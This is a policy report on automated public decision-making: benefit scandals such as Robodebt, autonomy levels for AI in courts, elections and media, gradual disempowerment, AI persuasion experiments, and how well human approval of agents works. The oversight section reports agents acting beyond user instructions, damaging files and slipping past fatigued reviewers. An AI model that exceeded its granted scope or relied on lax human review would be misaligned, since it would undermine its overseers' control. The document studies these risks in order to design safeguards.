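Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, had no proper legal authority. It averaged a person's income from tax records evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a shop worker might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits. The income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the worker would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The government claimed a debt unless the person could explain the difference.

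According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. No debt based on income averaging alone was valid, though some of these people may have owed something. The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and paid another A$112 million in a settlement.

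A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later uncovered new evidence about what officials had known. The Federal Court then approved a settlement of a further A$475 million (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, which appears to include the cancelled debts. Victims who choose an individual assessment won't receive their new payments until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the royal commission linked at least three suicides to the scheme and was confident there had been others.

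In the Netherlands, the tax office demanded full repayment of childcare benefits, sometimes over very small mistakes. A family that received €10,000 and couldn't document €200 of its own costs might have to return all €10,000. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) describes tens of thousands of wrongly accused parents between 2004 and 2019. Some lost their homes or marriages, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. In 2024, one couple was still trying to get its children back, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

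The Dutch government promised each family at least €30,000. An error rate is hard to state because the government has had trouble establishing who the victims were. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 recipients weren't victims. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million.

MiDAS, an automated system used by Michigan's unemployment agency, wrongly marked thousands of cases as fraud. It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, sent questionnaires to people under suspicion, and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93 percent of those the state later reviewed were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay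 another $20 million. A refund doesn't undo a prosecution, and some of the people falsely accused had faced criminal charges, according to Government Technology.

Human involvement didn't solve the problem in Michigan. Staff had taken some part in about 28,000 other fraud findings from the same period, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the drop from 93 percent doesn't measure how much the staff helped.

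### Why the errors lasted for years

AWS's engineers restored their missing database address in under three hours. MiDAS ran without human backup for 22 months, Robodebt lasted more than four years, and the Dutch demands continued for up to 15 years. In all three benefits cases, many victims knew something was wrong as soon as they got a letter. An assessor rating how reversible a civic decision is should therefore estimate how long the office would take to accept that it was wrong, which may be years after somebody first notices.

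One reason for the delay was that the victims were scattered. A power cut affects a whole street at once, but each person who received a Robodebt letter saw only one disputed sum and might have blamed a mistake in their own records. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal, and few recipients could compare them.

The Australian and Michigan systems also made people prove their innocence. Suppose an office writes to 10,000 people who owe nothing, and 30 percent don't reply because they are ill, have moved or don't understand the letter. The office then has 3,000 false debts on record, which look accurate because nobody has disputed them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that disability, disadvantage or distress kept some Australians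 from replying. In Michigan, poor notices caused people to miss the appeal deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

Officials trusted the output, and false debts looked like savings. Trust only partly explains Robodebt, though, because tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. Beach concludes that the lack of a legal basis was clear by 2017 at the latest, more than two years before the scheme stopped. Appeals helped parents in the Netherlands even less, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019.

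Better error reports wouldn't help much if officials ignore the ones they already have. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving an outside body the power to audit automated decisions, and that tribunals publish important first rulings so that others can rely on them. Carney finds in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

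### What carries over to modern AI

None of these systems was an AI agent. Robodebt and MiDAS mainly applied rules that people had written. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, with nationality among its inputs. But the demand for full repayment came from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

A current language model could probably avoid some of the errors by reading a payslip, seeing that the job ended in June, and asking the claimant about the months that didn't match. But a more capable model can't give an office legal authority it lacks, and if the office still treated a missing reply as proof of a debt, the model would assign false debts to people who never answered its questions.

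AI could also make the errors harder to prove. A lawyer could briefly explain why income averaging was wrong for anyone with irregular work, but a machine-learning model may treat two similar families differently for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A language model can then write a plausible justification for either result. According to Information Age, the royal commission warned that more sophisticated systems could do even more damage because people would struggle to understand how they went wrong.

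### The case for automation

Benefits offices that rely on human staff also harm claimants by making them wait. In 2024, Americans who applied for disability benefits waited more than seven months on average for a first decision. A correct approval that takes that long can leave a household as far behind on rent as a wrong refusal would.

Human decisions can also be inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 percent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the gap. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial in New York City by up to 42 percent with no rise in crime. This estimate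 came from a simulation, and nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, though the researchers tried to correct for that.

Manual checks don't reliably protect public money either. During the pandemic, Michigan's agency used the wrong eligibility criteria and paid $3.9 billion to about 347,000 people it later classed as ineligible, according to Bridge Michigan. An AI system that compared the agency's forms with the federal rules might have caught the error without deciding any claims.

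Many approvals need no judgement. Norway pays child benefit automatically for most newborns because the state already has the information it needs. Parents don't have to apply, and staff have more time for families whose situation is unclear. The system works without a learned model.

### Machines that may grant but not refuse

One popular compromise lets software approve requests but leaves refusals to a person. Canada's immigration department has used this approach for some visitor visas since 2018. Its software identifies straightforward applications and can approve the applicant's eligibility, while officers do the remaining checks and decide all refusals. A California law that took effect in 2025 similarly bars health insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary.

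The rule makes sense because a mistaken approval of a small benefit costs each taxpayer almost nothing, while a mistaken refusal can make a family lose its home. However, the rule can change how staff treat the remaining applicants. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 applicants are eligible, and software approves the 6,000 clearest cases with a 1 percent error rate. Caseworkers then review the other 4,000 applications, of which 2,060 deserve approval. They used to approve four in five applications, but now only about half qualify, and they know that the software didn't approve any of them. The office could mix in some of the clear cases without marking them, which would discourage staff from treating every file as suspect.

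An agency can also reverse an approval later. Michigan's agency warned more than 648,000 people that they might have to repay pandemic benefits because of its own error, before it granted waivers. A family that has to repay money it has already spent may be worse off than if it had never received it. An office that lets AI approve claims should therefore bear the cost of its own mistakes, unless the claimant lied.

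Fast approvals also attract fraud. The Detroit Free Press reported estimates that Michigan paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic and California more than $20 billion. AI didn't approve those claims, but the losses show how much criminals can take when an office pays quickly and checks lightly. A daily cap on total automatic payments would limit such losses, but it would also delay payments to honest claimants in a sudden recession.

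The rule fails completely where one person's gain is another's loss. If a city has ten flats and a hundred applicants, an agent that grants ten tenancies has also refused the other ninety applicants. The rule should also cover decisions that offices don't call refusals but that have the same effect, such as approving less than the full amount or letting a benefit expire.

### Courts, benefit offices and elections in 2025 and 2026

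Courts mostly limit AI to research, transcription and drafting. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, barred the state's lower courts from using AI to reach decisions. The American Arbitration Association gave AI a larger role in November 2025, when it introduced an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs the award.

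Using AI for drafting also carries risks. In 2025 two American federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare them. Lawyers for the losing sides had spotted the errors within weeks. Benefits claimants usually have no lawyer, so a similar mistake in a refusal letter could easily go uncorrected.

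Benefit offices are giving AI more of the work, as the plans in Florida and New Hampshire show. In 2024, Nevada signed a contract with Google for a system that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals for a referee to check. Officials hoped to cut hours of writing to minutes. That would help if referees spent the saved time on the evidence, but if managers gave them more cases instead, their signatures would be little assurance that they had checked the drafts.

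Some American counties use software to compare the signature on a postal ballot with those on file. When it finds no match, election workers compare the signatures themselves, so the software can accept a ballot but can't reject one.

Voter registers need more caution. In October 2025 Texas used a federal database to identify 2,724 registered voters as possible non-citizens, and counties gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration. Travis County officials found that about a quarter of those flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship to another state agency. This was data matching rather than AI, but it put the burden of proof on voters, as Robodebt had on benefit claimants. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, when a wrongly removed voter might not have time to get back on the register.

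### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella is probably the best-known example of AI in government, but there is little sign that it has made any decisions. According to Anliker, it began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant that answered questions and guided people through online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister and promised it would help clean up public procurement. Channels Television reports that a decree made Rama responsible for its creation and operation.

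More than a year later, the procurement system was still a plan. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that AI would enter procurement that autumn. But in a speech on the Media and Information Agency's government page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, online by mid-November, Rama said the state was ready to start building the system and Diella was still being prepared for the work. According to the same page, people will continue to make the decisions. Charter 97 cites a German think tank's view that Diella had already made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile with Rama's account.

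Diella's planned jobs carry very different risks. It would collect a bidder's documents from more than 40 public registers, which is useful and easy to check. It would also oversee technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. A specification can determine who wins before anyone bids, for example by requiring a feature that only one company sells. An official who only signed the final award would miss this.

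Using AI doesn't remove the people who could corrupt the process. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders, though Diella's development wasn't among them, and the investigation is ongoing. Anyone who controls an AI evaluator's instructions could favour a bidder more discreetly than by bribing a panel, so an outside auditor should be able to see every change to those instructions.

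### Levels for seven civic functions

These limits again use Feng and colleagues' levels. Michigan's experience suggests that level 1, where an official decides every step, isn't enough for decisions against a person. The official also needs the original evidence, the claimant's reply, and enough time and authority to disagree with the software.

| Function | Highest level for an AI agent | Limits and reasons |
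|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about benefits, courts and voting | Level 4 | Polling places and deadlines come from a fixed official list, because nobody can correct a missed vote |
| Approving routine benefits | Level 4 | The office caps daily payments and doesn't reclaim money it paid through its own error |
| Looking for fraud or mistakes in claims | Level 4 for comparing records, level 1 for anything after a match | A mismatch is a reason to look, and payments continue in the meantime |
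| Refusing, reducing or stopping a benefit, or claiming a debt | Level 1 | The office proves its case and hears the claimant first, because arrears don't restore a lost home |
| Removing a voter or rejecting a ballot | Level 1, with no bulk removals close to an election | Courts rarely rerun an election |
| Writing specifications and awarding public contracts | Level 1 | An award to one bidder refuses the others, and the specification can decide the winner |
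| Jailing or detaining someone | None, though AI may search records and check citations | Nobody can give back time in prison, and a judge has to hear the person and answer for the decision |

The last limit gives up some of the benefit that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated. Courts could recover part of it by running such a model on closed cases and showing judges where they had jailed people who posed little risk. The judges could then correct their habits without any defendant's freedom depending on the model's score.

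## Setting levels for news, culture and public debate

Culture, meaning here the news, art, beliefs and habits that people pass on to each other, is harder to rate than a court or a power grid because nobody has the authority to rule that a country's newspapers have become too alike or its debates too shallow. An appeal court, by contrast, can rule that a judge jailed the wrong person.

No single organisation runs news, culture and public debate, and thousands of editors, musicians, teachers and software companies each influence a small part. Their decline also causes no outage, since newspapers could keep appearing every morning while their reporting got steadily worse. People disagree about what a healthy culture looks like, so an assessor has no fixed standard to measure against, such as the 50 hertz frequency of a power grid. Most of the serious effects are cumulative, so an assessor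 who rated cultural functions one at a time would put nearly all of them in the lowest class.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

The main argument against such low ratings comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the long version of the paper on how people could lose their influence step by step. It makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
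2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Each system affects the others, so trouble in one makes trouble elsewhere more likely.
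6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive.

The second claim is the least familiar, because no society has ever run without its people. The nearest example is a state that lives on oil revenue, which depends less on its taxpayers and is often less responsive to them. Dependence on people has also protected culture. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation even if it harmed everyone who adopted it.

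People may not be able to rely on one societal system to correct failures in another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the state protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Their loss of influence could be permanent because they would have given up the money, votes and shared understanding they would need to reverse it. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option.

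Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people and how much from AI. They also suggest laws that limit AI autonomy in specific domains, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The incentive to evade a limit grows as AI becomes more useful, and countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't.

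### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of informal notes, accepts that AI may produce most culture but argues that producers would still have to please human customers, who would own the capital even if they no longer earned wages. People exploited by AI content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. The notes also rate a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what their owners want, as about a tenth as likely as a small group taking control or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. This difference matters less for limits on AI in culture, since most people would also lose their influence under a small ruling group.

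The same notes suggest dealing with the problem as it appears, with help from better AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, an earlier post by one of the paper's authors, argues against this kind of suggestion. By the time better AI arrives, it argues, weaker AI will have changed the companies and governments that build it, and the better AI will serve those changed institutions. The post also criticizes the tendency to pass the problem along, expecting the state to rescue the economy, culture to rescue the state, and so on.

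Another objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people if the AI is wiser than they are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, likewise doesn't treat deferring to AI as harmful in itself, only when it distorts users' picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also argue, organise and resist, and what people expect of a technology can change what happens, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. The future could therefore branch or reverse. This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but resistance needs leverage. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues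 are right that this need will fade, Jedlička's point is a reason to set limits early, while resistance still works.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people now. A country whose newspapers already serve their owners more than their readers has less to lose, but also fewer ways to notice the loss. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Gradual disempowerment* treats the risk as serious, but says it is very uncertain how likely it is and what would help. An authority can look at how AI is already affecting writing and opinion without first settling the question of human survival.

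### How much published text AI writes

A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The true share is much lower, though estimates vary with what researchers count. Pew Research Center sampled web pages of every kind, while Graphite, a search marketing firm, counted only articles and lists of at least 100 words. The AI share of those articles and lists has stayed near half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Search Engine Journal describes a preprint about new websites, written by researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers.

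| Sample | Share with signs of AI writing |
|---|---|
| English-language web pages of any age, July 2026 | 10 percent |
| Those published since November 2022 | More than a third |
| New websites, mid-2025 | 35 percent, including AI-assisted text |
| New online articles and lists, early 2026 | 49.9 percent |
| American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | About 9 percent, including partly AI-written text |

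None of these figures measures what people read. Graphite found that articles written mainly by AI mostly do not appear in Google's results, so although they make up half of new articles, they may account for far less than half of all reading.

The figures also depend on software that detects AI writing, which is better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. When Pew Research Center compared two detectors, they agreed on 96 percent of pages. But most pages are easy cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each cleared more than a third of the pages the other flagged. A regulator could use a detector to estimate a publisher's total, but fining a writer over one flagged article would be unfair.

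In the newspaper study, the flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written news to contain invented claims. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 94 percent of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI.

### Whether AI makes writing more alike

Earlier experiments suggested that AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes two of them. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He, essays that people wrote with a model varied less. In one by Doshi and Hauser, AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to each other. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a comparison of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

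AI may also change what people argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an AI model. About half of the 55 used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users showed no such changes. The researchers assigned access at random but let people choose how much to use the model, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

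Another of their tests avoids this problem. Three models edited 86 student essays from 2021, and the researchers compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger ones in a common direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, and a model added "until we can implement them efficiently".

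Measuring a whole society is harder. Researchers often use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, x, scaled to length 1. They then calculate the average similarity of n texts:

H = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ xᵢ · xⱼ

The sum covers every pair of different texts, and the product xᵢ · xⱼ is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Unrelated texts should score much lower, but with one such program, random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.92.

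Liu and Shu (2026) found in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that embedding cosine, a measure of how similar texts are, can mostly reflect how long they are. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, the similarity score was 0.064 higher at 150 words than at 10, a difference eight times the change Liu had reported. Replacing every comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. An apparent convergence on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange also disappeared after Liu and Shu corrected for length.

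Doshi and Hauser's result held up when Liu and Shu remeasured the stories with three different programs. AI can therefore narrow the range of what people write in an experiment, but the best check so far found no such effect across two large websites. An authority that claimed its country's culture was already converging would go beyond this evidence.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence that AI can change opinions is stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a short written message from it, and between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. Instructing models to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the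 argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. Methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

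A limit on length and speed might not work as well against attempts to change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, the one that relied on facts about the issue produced the fewest.

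All these participants were paid to take part, and the 2026 petition study suggests that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle outside a survey. The number of people an agent reaches can matter more than how persuasive each message is. Suppose a conversation raises agreement by 10 points and 40 percent of that increase remains after a month. If an agent talks to 5 percent of voters, average agreement across the electorate a month later is 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points higher. If it talks to half of them, average agreement is 2 points higher.

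### What people can undo

Cultural losses differ a good deal in how far people can reverse them.

| Loss | Undo path | Likely time | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false story | The publisher corrects it | Hours or days | The trust of people it accused, and decisions readers made before the correction |
| A changed norm, such as no longer expecting friends to write their own letters | People persuade each other to change back | Years or decades | The experience of those who never knew the older norm |
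| A lost craft | Surviving practitioners teach it | Years | Whatever nobody wrote down, once the last practitioner dies |
| A closed newsroom | Somebody pays for a new one | Years | Reporters' contacts, and a record of events nobody covered |

A false story is the easiest failure to notice and usually the easiest to correct. Closing a newsroom may do more lasting harm, because reporters hired later can't go back and attend the council meetings that went uncovered. It also makes false stories harder to correct, since fewer people are checking. A newsroom is a fallback in the same sense as the fallbacks for power grids and payments, and an authority should rate it by what depends on it.

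A changed norm is the hardest to rate. Nobody can order people to change back, but norms sometimes reverse on their own, and many people may prefer the new one. An assessor should record the change without assuming it is a loss.

A craft can survive if someone keeps paying people to practice it. Carpenters rebuild Japan's Ise Shrine every twenty years, which gives each generation a chance to learn from the one before. If a publisher stops hiring junior reporters because AI can do their work, it may later have no experienced reporters to promote.

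### The case against limits

Small effects from AI-written work add up where institutions rely on it, though opponents of limits can fairly say that a single AI-written article or song is trivial. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, 21 percent of which were written by AI, according to detection software. The AI-written reviews gave scores about one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant, so the conference's standards changed without anyone choosing to change them. If AI writes one of a paper's four reviews, the paper's average score rises by about a quarter of a point, which could decide whether a borderline paper gets in.

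The low visibility of AI-written articles in Google suggests that readers aren't stuck with them. But readers can choose to avoid these articles only if they know which ones are AI-written, and most newspapers in the American study didn't tell them. The demand argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* has a similar gap, because customers' satisfaction may not protect variety. Heavy AI users were satisfied with essays that sounded less like them.

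A culture may recover only in part, regaining its creativity but not its power to shape events. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever, partly thanks to modern tools. Yet these cultures have little influence over the states around them.

The most serious objection is the danger of censorship. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that a state that decides what cultural expression is acceptable in a world full of AI would gain unprecedented power over its citizens. China's planned standards for AI agents in media may carry the same danger. A government could suppress a critical article by calling it AI-written, and the charge would be hard to disprove because AI-text detectors are unreliable.

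This objection rules out any system in which officials approve what people publish. It applies less to a rule that limits only how much an agent may publish or promote without a person, regardless of the opinions expressed. Even then, an independent body should apply the rule, and writers who use AI for help with their own work should be exempt. The exemption leaves part of the problem unsolved, because heavy AI help can change an essay's argument even when a person signs it.

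### Limits on totals

Approving each item separately doesn't control cumulative change. Suppose a company owns 20 local newspapers and its AI agent writes 400 stories a day. An editor who spent one minute on each would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to approve them all, and would probably stop reading carefully. Even an editor who read every story carefully would have no reason to reject an accurate match report. After three years of reasonable approvals, the company may have dismissed most of its reporters and local councils may meet with no journalist present, though nobody ever decided how much of the papers AI should write.

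A publisher or regulator could instead cap the AI share, either of what a company publishes or of what people read. One company's agent might write half its stories but attract only 10 percent of its readers' time, while another's might write 10 percent of the stories and attract 60 percent of the time. A 30 percent cap on published stories would restrict only the first company, whereas the same cap on reading time would restrict only the second. Capping reading time makes more sense if the concern is influence. Publishers and platforms already collect the readership figures they would need, and could keep to the cap by promoting AI-written items less.

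No research has established a safe AI share, so any figure would be a judgement. Public broadcasters could start by capping their own. Requiring private publishers to report their AI share would interfere less with free expression than a legal cap, and the reports would show whether a cap was necessary.

European law already requires labels on some AI output. Labels help readers who want to avoid AI output, and they make it easier to measure how much is published. They can't do much to limit that amount by themselves, because readers may stop noticing a label that appears on half of all articles.

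Requiring human editorial responsibility for single items doesn't protect variety, but it is still worthwhile because it protects accuracy. Invented claims can ruin someone's reputation, and the injured person needs an editor who has to answer for them.

The surest way to protect human work is to pay for it. A public fund could require each newspaper it supports to keep a minimum number of reporters covering councils and courts. This would cost money every year, but it would preserve jobs that owners might otherwise cut, without requiring anyone to judge what an article says.

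The limits below again use Feng and colleagues' levels, including level 2, where a person shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.

| Function | Highest level for an AI agent | Limit on the total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations and museum labels | Level 4 | None at first | People can ignore or correct a mistake cheaply |
| Weather, sports results and other reports from checked data | Level 4, with labels | A cap on their share of reading, and a minimum number of reporters | Each report is harmless, but together they can replace a newsroom |
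| News and opinion on public affairs | Level 2, and a named editor decides what to publish | The publisher reports the AI share | Invented claims harm people, and heavy AI help can change an argument |
| Ranking a news feed | Level 4, but people set its goals | A cap on the reach of items published without a person | Nobody can approve each ranking, and reach determines influence |
| Political conversations on behalf of a campaign | Level 4, with disclosure and claims that a person has checked | A cap on how many people the campaign's agents contact | Small effects on each voter add up, and persuasive models tend to be less accurate |
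| Summarising replies to a public consultation | Level 2 | Officials read a random sample of the original replies | A summary can make strong opinions look neutral |

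## Checking that the limits hold in use

The way an office uses an AI agent can change until the agent's permit no longer describes it. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to compare claimants' records, and the permit requires a caseworker to decide whether to stop anyone's payments. At first the caseworkers read every file. A year later they accept almost everything the agent flags, because it is usually right. An engineer gave the agent permission to edit payment records so that it could fix a fault, and nobody has withdrawn that permission. The fraud team has started using the agent's flags to choose whom to prosecute, a function that nobody has rated. The last two people who could run the checks by hand have retired.

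### Whether people really check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93 percent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Experiments that include requests people should refuse give better evidence of how careful they are.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. When the prompt described only the next action, people approved 55 percent of the unsafe ones. When it also showed the instructions and the agent's earlier steps, they still approved 24 to 33 percent, depending on the layout. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86 to 88 percent instead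 of 92.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still allowed these seven 40 percent of the time. Some of those approvals were reasonable, because one of the seven actions was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people were happy to allow. Without the call, the figure is 32 percent.

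Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules beforehand, and blocked fewer of the extra actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions the agent asked about. People reported a high sense of control whichever method they used, so an office can't rely on supervisors' own reports to judge whether supervision works.

Part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show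 how often review succeeds.

People also make mistakes when they have time to read. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra effort. An office that makes caseworkers write a justification only when they disagree with the agent therefore encourages them to agree.

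Training may help people reject wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases, while cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did so in 3.9 percent. But cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and the experiment didn't test whether people notice problems that the AI fails to mention.

### Anthropic's measurements of autonomy

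Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies real work instead of experiments. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

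Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also starts with approvals switched on, so some people may be changing a default they never wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls (single uses of a software tool by an agent). It found some kind of safeguard in 80 percent and apparent human involvement in 73 percent. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions. A person could spend five minutes reviewing each of those, but reviewing all 1,000 calls that way would take 83 hours.

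Those percentages are rough. A Claude model classified the calls, and it tended to overestimate human involvement. It classified each call separately, so it couldn't detect whether many harmless calls added up to a large change. It also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, or determine whether a person reviewed the work later. The data covers only Anthropic's customers, between late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The share of irreversible actions could be far higher in a benefits office.

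Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the experiments on approval also suggest that people are poor safeguards when they face many requests. The argument is weaker where an interruption would come too late. A programmer can usually test an agent's code and restore the previous version, but a caseworker who interrupts after a family's payments have stopped may find that the family has already missed its rent.

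### What happens to people's skills

The best-known study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for growths that could become cancer, such as adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In examinations without the tool, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

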